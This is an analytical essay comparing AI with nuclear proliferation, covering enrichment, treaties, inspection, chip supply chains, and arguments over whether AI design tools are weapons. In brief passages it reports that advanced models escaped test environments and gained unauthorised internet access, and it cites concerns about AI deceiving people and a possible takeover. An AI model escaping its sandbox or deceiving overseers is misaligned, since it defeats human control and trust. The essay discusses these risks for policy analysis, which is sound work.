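# Comparing AI with nuclear weapons proliferation, and why AI that designs algorithms and chips is not a weapon

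## What is nuclear proliferation, and which parts of AI are compared to it?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the means to make them, to more states or groups. Governments have tried to limit it since the 1940s with treaties, inspections, export controls, promises to protect allies and, a few times, air strikes. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Company heads, scientists and officials now often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons, and some want an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

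Comparing AI to nuclear weapons has an obvious difficulty, because an AI system can help design software, algorithms and chips, including those that go into the next AI system, while a bomb cannot help anyone design a better bomb. People who want strict controls on AI and people who oppose them both argue from this difference. To judge either argument, a reader needs to know roughly how a state gets a bomb and how a company gets an AI model.

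### Why fissile material is the hard part

A nuclear power station and a nuclear bomb release energy by the same process, a chain reaction. When a neutron, one of the particles in the core of an atom, strikes an atom of uranium-235, the atom can split. The split releases energy and a few more neutrons, some of which split other uranium-235 atoms in turn. If every split caused two more, a single split would lead to more than a thousand in the tenth round and more than a billion in the thirtieth. Power station operators hold the rate steady by keeping some of the neutrons away from further uranium-235 atoms, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's primer *What is a Chain Reaction?*, and they use the heat to make steam. In a bomb, the rate grows out of control within a tiny fraction of a second.

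Uranium straight from the mine cannot be used in a bomb. Only 0.72 percent of it is uranium-235, according to the IAEA's *What is Uranium?* (2023), and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Raising the share of uranium-235, called enrichment, is slow and expensive. The two kinds of uranium are chemically identical, so chemical reactions cannot separate them, and their masses differ by only 1.27 percent, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. The usual method is to turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in fast cylinders called centrifuges. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Operators then spin that richer gas again, many times over.

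Plutonium, the other bomb material, hardly occurs in nature. It builds up in reactor fuel while the reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant can extract it from the spent fuel. In the proliferation debate, "fissile material" means highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and every nuclear weapon requires at least one of them.

Know-how turned out to be a much weaker barrier than fissile material. Carl Robichaud, who has spent more than a decade funding work on nuclear security, writes in the magazine Asterisk that knowledge of how to build the weapons soon spread despite secrecy, and that even countries of modest means, such as Pakistan and North Korea, could build them with enough dedication. The obstacle was getting the material, and he concludes that the plants that produce it deserve special scrutiny.

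### One technology, two uses

Those plants are a problem because enrichment is dual-use: it serves both peaceful and harmful purposes. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons use about 90 percent. Most of the work of reaching 90 percent is already done at 5 percent. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent, a plant has to remove about 860 of the others, which leaves seven in 140. To get from there to 90 percent, it has to remove only about 130 more. Each later atom takes more work to remove, so this count slightly overstates the share of the work done by 5 percent. *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), an explainer from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, puts that share at about 70 percent.

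Iran has enriched large quantities of uranium to 60 percent, and going from 60 to 90 percent is easier than getting to 60, according to Down To Earth's *What is uranium enrichment and how is it used for nuclear bombs?*. The same article describes the centrifuge technology for reactor fuel and for weapons as exactly the same. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, writes that weapons uranium would have to come from plants specially designed to enrich to at least 90 percent. These claims can both be true, because a plant set up for reactor fuel does not produce bomb material as it stands, but a state that can build and run one already has the machines and most of the skill needed to make it.

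### Nine states, one treaty and an inspectorate

The nine nuclear-armed states are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026 (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

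Nine nuclear-armed states is far fewer than people once expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Robichaud's explanation in Asterisk is mostly political. Most governments weighed the advantages and drawbacks and decided against the bomb, though some two dozen still keep part of the means to build one as a hedge. Security guarantees from the superpowers made having a bomb less useful, while export controls and the threat of sanctions or force made pursuing one harder and riskier. If Robichaud is right, the scarcity of fissile material slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and made cheating harder, but it was not the only reason so few states built them. Whether similar controls would work for AI chips may therefore depend on whether governments would have similar political reasons for restraint.

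The main legal instrument is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which dates from 1968 and came into force in 1970. The treaty (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to hand over weapons or help others to make them. Every other member promises not to make or acquire them, and accepts inspection of all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In exchange, members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a claim to share in the related trade and science, and all of them, including the nuclear-weapon states, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. A member can leave on three months' notice. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined,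 and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare a state's records with the material actually there, and they install cameras and tamper-proof seals. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Their work is easier because fissile material gives off measurable radiation and inspectors can detect tiny traces of it.

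Experts disagree about how well this works. In a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis call the agency's record extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. Robichaud thinks a careful and patient cheater would probably succeed. Under a basic agreement, a state declares which sites and materials are open to inspection, and wider access depends on an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol. The IAEA reported that 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had this protocol in force in 2024, and that it could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. Inspectors also need the government to let them in. Iran has kept them out of its bombed enrichment sites since the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025,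 and its stock of highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

The treaty is legally intact, with 191 parties, but politically weak. Its 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failure largely to a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Many Iranian politicians now want to leave the treaty, although the foreign minister said on 1 November that Iran upholds its commitments (Khatiri, 2026, *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*).

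### What goes into an AI model

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and outputs a prediction, such as the next word. The numbers it multiplies by are the model weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, the developer's computers run a passage through the model and compare its predicted next word with the actual one. They calculate whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the prediction, then shift all the weights a little in the better direction. They repeat this over trillions of words. In later rounds, they adjust the weights to favour answers that people or automatic checks have rated well.

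The developer therefore needs data, algorithms and compute. Data is the text, code, images and other examples that the model learns from, much of it from the public web. Algorithms are the methods that determine how the calculation is laid out and how the weights change. Compute is the computing power, supplied by specialised chips, needed to train the model and then run it.

People compare compute to uranium more often than any other ingredient of AI. Analysts measure compute in floating-point operations, which are single calculations on decimal numbers, and regulatory proposals often set a threshold of around 10^25 of them for one training run. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) treat total training compute as a key determinant of what a model can do. They cite an estimate that the compute behind top models grew 1.5 billion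 times in fourteen years, or about four and a half times a year. They are arguing for a worldwide means of halting large training runs, so they have good reason to stress compute. They also admit the main weakness of this focus, which is that any fixed limit on compute goes out of date as better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the amount of AI capability that a given amount of compute yields. Nothing similar has happened with uranium, because a bomb-maker with better ideas still needs fissile material.

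Training an AI model produces a file of weights. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Anyone who has the file can copy the model and, with enough chips, run it. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall once they are downloaded.

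Writers disagree about whether AI has an equivalent of fissile material. Afina and Lewis argue that it doesn't, because bombs need special materials that inspectors can detect, while AI is "essentially software-based and general-purpose" and would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially if it is open-source. In Asterisk, Robichaud considers compute AI's most likely limiting factor, since inspectors could find and watch large clusters of chips, though it would be hard to tell from outside whether the chips were being used for good or harm. The disagreement is mostly between a focus on training models and a focus on copying and running them. Training a leading model from scratch takes an enormous number of chips, which someone can count, but the finished model can be copied by file transfer, and a single copy runs on a small fraction of the hardware that trained it.

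### Who makes the chips

The supply of AI chips is very concentrated, which is a large part of why people compare them to uranium. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer. AMD and Google also design chips, and Huawei is the main designer in China. They design and check circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Nvidia, AMD and Google own no factories for their advanced chips. They rely mainly on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them, and on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for memory chips.

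A chip factory uses light to print circuit patterns onto discs of silicon, layer by layer. It prints the finest patterns on the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells commercially. Cloud companies and AI developers install the finished chips, often by the hundred thousand, in data centres that draw as much electricity as a city.

An enrichment plant could correspond to either a chip factory or a data centre. It resembles a chip factory because it turns a common raw material into a scarce and valuable one, and a data centre because it is a large site full of machines that can serve a peaceful or a dangerous purpose depending on how its owners run it. People make both comparisons. The table lists the usual pairings, all of which still need to be tested.

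| Nuclear side | AI side | Why people pair them | What could break the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | AI chips | Costly physical goods from few producers, and nobody can build the end product without them | Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a given capability takes; chips can be used again for other work |
| Bomb | Trained model | The finished product, and the thing whose spread people fear | Anyone with the weights can copy a model, and a model does useful work, including design work |
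| Bomb design | Algorithm | Knowledge, which leaks and travels easily | A better algorithm partly makes up for missing chips; a bomb design never makes up for missing fissile material |
| Enrichment plant | Chip factory or data centre | Large, expensive sites that outsiders can find and that serve more than one purpose | A chip factory makes the scarce input and a data centre uses it, so the same rules may not suit both |

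## Who compares AI with nuclear weapons, and what do they claim?

Elon Musk has described AI as far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, a physicist on the American bomb programme. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, often mentions the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI. CIA director John Ratcliffe has also compared AI with nuclear weapons. These examples come from a September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika carried in Russian. The article's two authors think the comparison is misleading. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an article for the defence site War on the Rocks, notes that analysts have also likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials,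 but that the nuclear comparison appears to have prevailed.

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons can mean different things. Some mean that AI could do as much harm as a nuclear war, and some only that it has good and bad uses. Others mean that the United States should race to build AI, that selling AI chips to China amounts to arming an enemy, or that governments should copy the institutions that deal with nuclear weapons. None of these claims follows from the others. Gibbons, for instance, takes the danger seriously but thinks that talk of a new Manhattan Project misdirects policy.

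### Harm on the scale of nuclear war

In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They compared the size of the worst outcome but did not explain how it would happen.

Gibbons points out that a president can launch nuclear weapons that kill vast numbers of people within half an hour, while the head of an AI company cannot. The harm from a released model would come later, through people who use it to develop a biological weapon, for example, or to attack a power grid. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, an international security research centre at Stanford University, argues that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack risks bringing back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race. It considers nuclear winter,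 the long global cooling that could follow a nuclear war, a closer comparison.

The evidence differs as well. Two atomic bombs destroyed cities, so nobody has to argue about whether they can, but AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that advanced models had got out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, this alarmed Washington but did no large-scale damage, and it is too remote from most people's lives to keep up political pressure for oversight.

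Elisabeth Röhrlich of the University of Vienna, who has written a history of the IAEA, thinks it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima in 1945 persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she points out that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build, and that several people prominent in the early nuclear age thought they could not prevent the spread. So the lack of an AI disaster is a good reason to be unsure how bad AI could get, but a weaker explanation of why governments have not agreed on controls.

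Gibbons accepts one part of the comparison, which is that few people make the decisions. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and a handful of company heads decide when to release a powerful model. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an order that breaks the laws of war, whereas AI executives answer to investors. Amodei himself published an essay in June 2026 calling for governments to stop the release of risky models.

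### A technology with good and bad uses

In 2019 Bill Gates said that AI, like nuclear technology, was "both promising and dangerous", according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Amodei has gone further and described the most powerful models as nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Both are saying that AI is dual-use, which is also true of chemistry and aircraft. A common reply is that nuclear technology had a clear line between its peaceful and dangerous uses, and AI has none. The *Foreign Affairs* article makes a milder claim, according to Digi24's Romanian summary, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*. It says that nuclear technology has fairly well-bounded uses, while AI can be used in almost any sector.

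Röhrlich disputes that the nuclear line was ever clear. She writes that most proliferation crises were disagreements about where it ran. States settled the thresholds through political, legal and technical bargaining, and adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. The dispute over Iran's enriched uranium supports her view.

Röhrlich is right that people drew the nuclear line, but those governments could base it on a physical measurement. An inspector can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample, and two governments can accept the result while disagreeing about what it permits. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI, and people who want to draw a line there would first have to find one. Training compute indicates roughly how capable a model might be, but not what the model is for. The same model can find a flaw in a program for someone who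 wants to repair it or for someone who wants to break in.

### A new Manhattan Project

In its 2024 report to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official advisory body, proposed modelling AI development on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, the commission's top recommendation was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches human abilities across all areas. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

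The case for such a programme is that a rival is also racing and that coming second would be dangerous. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth argues that the United States and China would be safer if they slowed down together, but each must assume that the other could cheat, so each may find it safer to keep going. He illustrates the danger with an image from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, in which two enemies stand in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither would strike one on purpose, but either could start the fire by provocation or accident.

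Gibbons discusses the origins of the Manhattan Project. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be building a bomb. Late in life Einstein called signing it his biggest regret. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) gives a reason for regret. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had no serious nuclear programmes during the war, so the Americans were racing alone. They spent 0.4 percent of national output on the programme in 1944, brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, and gave Soviet spies secrets to steal. The article also grants that, given their poor intelligence, the scientists were surely right to push for the programme in 1942.

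That concession moves the argument from whether racing is ever wise to whether anyone else is in the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points to evidence that Americans may be misreading China's AI priorities. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who says of Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Einstein's regret is less relevant if the American picture of China is right, but if it is wrong, the commission could be repeating the mistake of 1939.

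The paper *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions behind a race to artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) imply that the race could start a war, whatever China is doing now. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If so, China would have every reason to see an American lead as a threat to its survival. The argument works only against people who accept both assumptions. Someone who expects a smaller advantage can reject the argument, but also has less reason to want a crash programme.

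Other writers draw different lessons from the same project. Burnham and Fixler (2025), in *The National Interest*, credit its success to the scientists America attracted from Europe and to openness among close allies, which would support welcoming foreign researchers more than building a secret government laboratory. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an essay on Common Dreams, uses the project to argue that scientists have considerable influence over what gets built and a corresponding moral responsibility.

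### Selling chips to China

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that selling advanced AI chips to China was a bit like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He made the same comparison in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to dev.ua's *Huang called it "crazy" to compare the sale of AI chips*, he argued there that China is several years behind the United States in making such chips in large numbers, and that America has no reason to give the Chinese AI industry a "giant boost" at a critical time.

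Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, replied in April on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the comparison was crazy. "We're not enriching uranium," he said, adding that China can eventually make chips for itself. He has also argued that tough controls push Chinese companies to build their own chips and software, which would leave the world with two separate AI industries and weaken American leadership. He estimates that the Chinese market is worth up to $50 billion a year to Nvidia. By then the Trump administration had approved sales of one advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, in return for 25 percent of the revenue, but national security concerns had delayed the sales and Nvidia had earned nothing from them.

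Huang was blunter when he spoke to a Stanford class in May. He said that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip that most AI runs on, and that he recommends them to his family but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody, "so that analogy is stupid." Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* quotes him at length.

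Amodei was worried about the tens of thousands of chips that go into a large data centre, not a student with a gaming computer, so Huang's Stanford reply doesn't address his concern. Quantity matters for uranium too. But a chip is not a weapon, however many of them a country buys. Selling chips to China is closer to selling centrifuges, which also have a legitimate use and also make it quicker to develop something dangerous. Amodei's wording leaves out the legitimate use. Huang plays down the military use. He told the Stanford class that the Chinese military would avoid American chips just as the Pentagon avoids Chinese ones, but Tom's Hardware cites public documents showing that Chinese universities with close ties to the arms industry had acquired servers with Nvidia's A100 chips.

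Huang's April reply is more serious, and it shows that both men think China will eventually make its own advanced chips. They disagree about how much the years until then matter. If those years decide which country leads in AI for a long time, delaying China is worth a lot of lost sales. If they don't, the United States gives up a large market and speeds up a competitor in exchange for a temporary lead. The comparison with North Korea cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how fast AI improves and how much it contributes to its own improvement. Both men also have money at stake, because Nvidia would profit from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

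### Nuclear institutions as a model

Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also cited it as an example in an interview. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) wrote *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* in response to that interview. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an arrangement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with adequate domestic AI regulation could have powerful chips.

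The *Foreign Affairs* article acknowledges the appeal of the comparison, since far fewer states have the bomb than Kennedy feared and the world has gone 81 years without a nuclear war. But it questions whether treaties and inspectors deserve most of the credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes because the United States promised them protection and trade and threatened to withdraw military support. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies and turned towards regional cooperation. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build the bomb and succeeded.

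The world has avoided nuclear war partly through good management and partly through luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane also strayed into Soviet airspace by accident, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

All this weakens the case for a treaty or an inspectorate that relies on goodwill. It weakens the case for strict controls on AI less, because supporters of such controls could reply that pressure from a superpower often worked. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) warns that people compare AI with the nuclear arms race partly because they find it comforting that the world got through it. That comfort is misplaced if luck played a large part in the outcome.

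In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, the nuclear policy specialists LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent work, and should come before aiming for international frameworks. They say the same was true of nuclear weapons.

### What scholars use the comparison for

Academic researchers have mostly used the nuclear past more cautiously. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw on nuclear history or policy to give advice about AI, found by searching academic databases, the web and reference lists. It groups them by the problem they address. Some deal with the early years of a powerful technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after the war. Others deal with rivalry and security between states, or with international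 institutions and agreements. A newer, fairly optimistic group deals with safety rules inside a country. These works often draw on the regulation of nuclear power stations and have little to do with nuclear weapons.

Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies are not much alike. It gives researchers concepts to adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure would deter any state from trying to dominate through superintelligence. Researchers can also draw warnings from the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work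 in the hope that secrecy will keep them ahead. The comparison also makes bold ideas easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy to the United Nations in the Baruch Plan, which failed. Writers draw different lessons for AI from that failure, and one case can't show which is right. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that does the same. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), Rob Maness, a former nuclear war planner, writes that the plan died because "the first mover", the United States, "would not surrender superiority on a promise",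 and that nobody should now ask America to freeze AI development while China expands.

Hatz's method probably favours her conclusion, because she left out works that discussed the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations. A researcher who thought the comparison worthless had little reason to write anything that would qualify. She also shows what scholars use the comparison for, but not whether their advice is good. Her finding still answers critics who reject the comparison merely because the technologies differ, since a difference can itself be instructive. For example, in another of the 43 works, Hickey (2024) studied a Cold War missile treaty and concluded that future inspectors will need AI systems whose civilian and military versions can be told apart.

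Like the critics, most of the scholars she reviewed would not call the whole competition over AI an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy, and not a specific weapon.

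## Why is a tool that designs algorithms and chips different from a weapon?

Electricity is a general-purpose technology too, but an electric current cannot draw up plans for a better power station. AI systems already write much of the software that goes into training their successors. An AI system is a design tool when people use it to produce or improve software, algorithms or chip designs. The case for treating such a tool differently from a weapon has five steps:

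1. Someone who uses a weapon gets destruction, or influence over people who fear destruction.
2. Someone who uses a design tool gets a design, meaning instructions for making something.
3. Some of those designs are for parts of the tool. An AI system can suggest a cheaper training method, write the code for it or improve the layout of a chip, and its developers can use all of these to build the next system.
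4. An explosion contains no instructions for making anything.
5. So using AI can add to its owner's ability to make better AI, while using a bomb leaves its owner with one bomb fewer.

How much AI contributes to its successors has to be measured, and the answer may differ between algorithms and chips. The claim about explosions is not quite true either, because weapons designers learned a great deal from tests. Even if all five steps hold, concluding that AI is safer or more dangerous than a bomb would require further assumptions.

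### What changes when the product is a design

The first difference is how much an early or crude version is worth. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even the oldest and least sophisticated bomb transforms a state's position. They point to the strikes on the Iranian enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025, which aimed to stop Iran from getting its first bomb. The value of aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity was never binary, and neither is that of AI, whose usefulness depends on how well it performs.

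The first bomb matters far more than the hundredth, though "binary" is a little strong. A state with a single bomb could lose it in a surprise attack, which is why nuclear states have spent so much on extra warheads and on submarines to hide them in. AI has no step comparable to building a first bomb that a government could prevent, so a government can only try to affect how far behind a rival is.

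Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception. They write that superintelligence could give whoever builds it a lasting advantage, which would make the value of AI binary after all. They set this possibility aside because the concept is ambiguous and unproven, and because AI is valuable well before that point. The exception matters more for a design tool than for an aircraft carrier, because a tool that designs algorithms and chips can help build a better version of itself.

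Nuclear weapons also differ from AI models in that they usually serve their purpose, deterrence, without exploding. An AI model does nothing until somebody runs it, and then it mostly does ordinary work. About one person in ten was using large AI models by early 2026, according to *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out that nuclear suppliers can keep peaceful and military uses apart in a way AI developers can't, because a country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. They note that the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this separation.

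France extracts plutonium to make fresh reactor fuel, so Klyman and Piliero overstate the nuclear side when they write that extraction has no peaceful purpose. Their comparison with AI still holds, because a government can supply a reactor and withhold the enrichment plant, but nobody knows how to build a model that writes excellent software and cannot write harmful software.

A design tool can also upset a military balance without being a weapon. Pruet and colleagues recall the marine chronometer, a clock made for commercial navigation. It let ships work out their longitude and brought European navies to coasts that had been safe from them. They then suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so that a decade brings a century's worth of advances. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science of finding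 submarines would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's working life. Nuclear deterrence relies heavily on submarines that an enemy can't find, so better sensors could weaken it without anyone building a new bomb. The factor of ten is an illustration, not a forecast, and it comes from a company that sells AI. This route is still plausible, and a treaty that counted weapons would not cover it.

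The ease of copying a model matters more when the model is a design tool, because each running copy works like another designer. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects systems within a couple of years that match people across all cognitive domains and "vastly outnumber humanity". The supply of chips would limit how many could work at once. Copying can also close a gap between rivals as quickly as it opens one, because a rival who steals the weights gets the same designers.

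Finally, far more people want AI than want nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero note that in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Few governments, if any, seem to have decided against AI as most decided against the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to give up something that most of them did not much want, while a similar treaty on AI in general would require them to give up something that their hospitals, banks and armies use every day. A treaty on only the few most powerful models would require much less.

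### The case against nuclear-style control

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that AI is "not a weapon at all", let alone a weapon of mass destruction. They accept that AI might help a country acquire such weapons, but so might having more physics PhDs, and governments don't regulate advanced degrees as they regulate weapons. They would rather improve the bodies that already set rules for particular industries. The American think tank NIPP, which prefers competition with China to a treaty limiting AI, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects artificial general intelligence to spread much as other non-explosive technologies have.

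The comparison with PhDs is weaker than it looks. A physicist takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, can refuse a job, and can work in only one place at a time. None of this applies to a model, which can run in as many copies as the hardware allows. That hardware costs a few thousand dollars, or a few million for the largest models.

Patel made a fuller case in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department had declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers like the Chinese firm Huawei. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. He thought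 Anthropic should expect similar treatment because its own chief executive compares AI with nuclear weapons.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel rejects the comparison because a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI is closer to industrialisation. By Thompson's reasoning, governments during the Industrial Revolution could have seized any factory and ruined any manufacturer who refused an order. Industry did make new weapons possible, including chemical weapons, bombers and eventually nuclear bombs, but free societies restricted those weapons and left industry in private hands. Patel wants the same for AI, with bans on destructive uses such as cyberattacks and on abuses by the government. He fears the government would use vague laws about "catastrophic risk" against its critics.

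The history of chemical weapons partly supports him. Governments banned the use of poison gas in war and kept the chemical industry. But the ban came in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, ten years after the first large gas attack and after gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers. Banning end uses worked tolerably well for a danger that people could survive and learn from. It is a worse plan if people might not survive the first serious misuse, or if the next version of the danger appears before the law is in place. Chakravorti (2026), in *Foreign Policy*, rejects the comparison with the Industrial Revolution for similar reasons, and thinks the early nuclear years, with their brinkmanship and inadequate institutions, are a better guide.

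Patel's argument openly relies on his expectation that many companies will compete at every layer of the AI supply chain. He agrees that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead looked insurmountable, it should not be a private company. Horowitz and Kahn rely on much the same assumption, because AI keeps its graded value only as long as no one's lead becomes permanent. Both arguments therefore depend on the design loop being slow enough, or shared widely enough, for rivals to keep up.

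His view of the loop has since changed. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He also told the economist Tyler Cowen in October that a takeover by AI systems was very plausible if they remained as willing to deceive people as they are now. This doesn't contradict his March argument, since several companies could speed up together. But if a year of research soon produces as much progress as several years used to, a six-month lag will be a much larger gap than before, and he would need to defend his expectation of many evenly matched suppliers better than he did.

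### The case that AI is the more dangerous

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, begin with the same difference and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*, they said, "Nukes don't make stronger nukes, but AI makes stronger AI." They gave three examples. One model had generated its own training data, picked out the examples that raised its test scores, and trained on them. Another had made a quarter of the code it worked on run two and a half times faster. And OpenAI had built a speech transcription program that could turn podcasts and videos into more text for training.

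These examples show that AI can supply inputs for developing AI, but not that the process is self-reinforcing. Transcribing podcasts, for instance, is a one-off gain because it adds a stock of text that the developer can use up. Harris and Raskin nevertheless spoke of a "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself keeps growing. That would require each improvement to make the next one easier, or at least not much harder, and they don't establish this in the talk.

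They also said that AI strengthens every other arms race, because the same system can help people working on biological weapons or hacking. The submarine example from Pruet and colleagues applies the same idea to more respectable work. This argument doesn't depend on a feedback loop, so someone who thinks AI research will soon run into diminishing returns can still worry about it.

By 2026 Raskin had stated the missing premise. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, he repeats the slogan and says that companies are automating coding first because an automated programmer can become an automated AI researcher. He argues that whoever gets there first "theoretically gets a runaway lead" and could then hack its enemies, shut down their AI and dominate weapons development.

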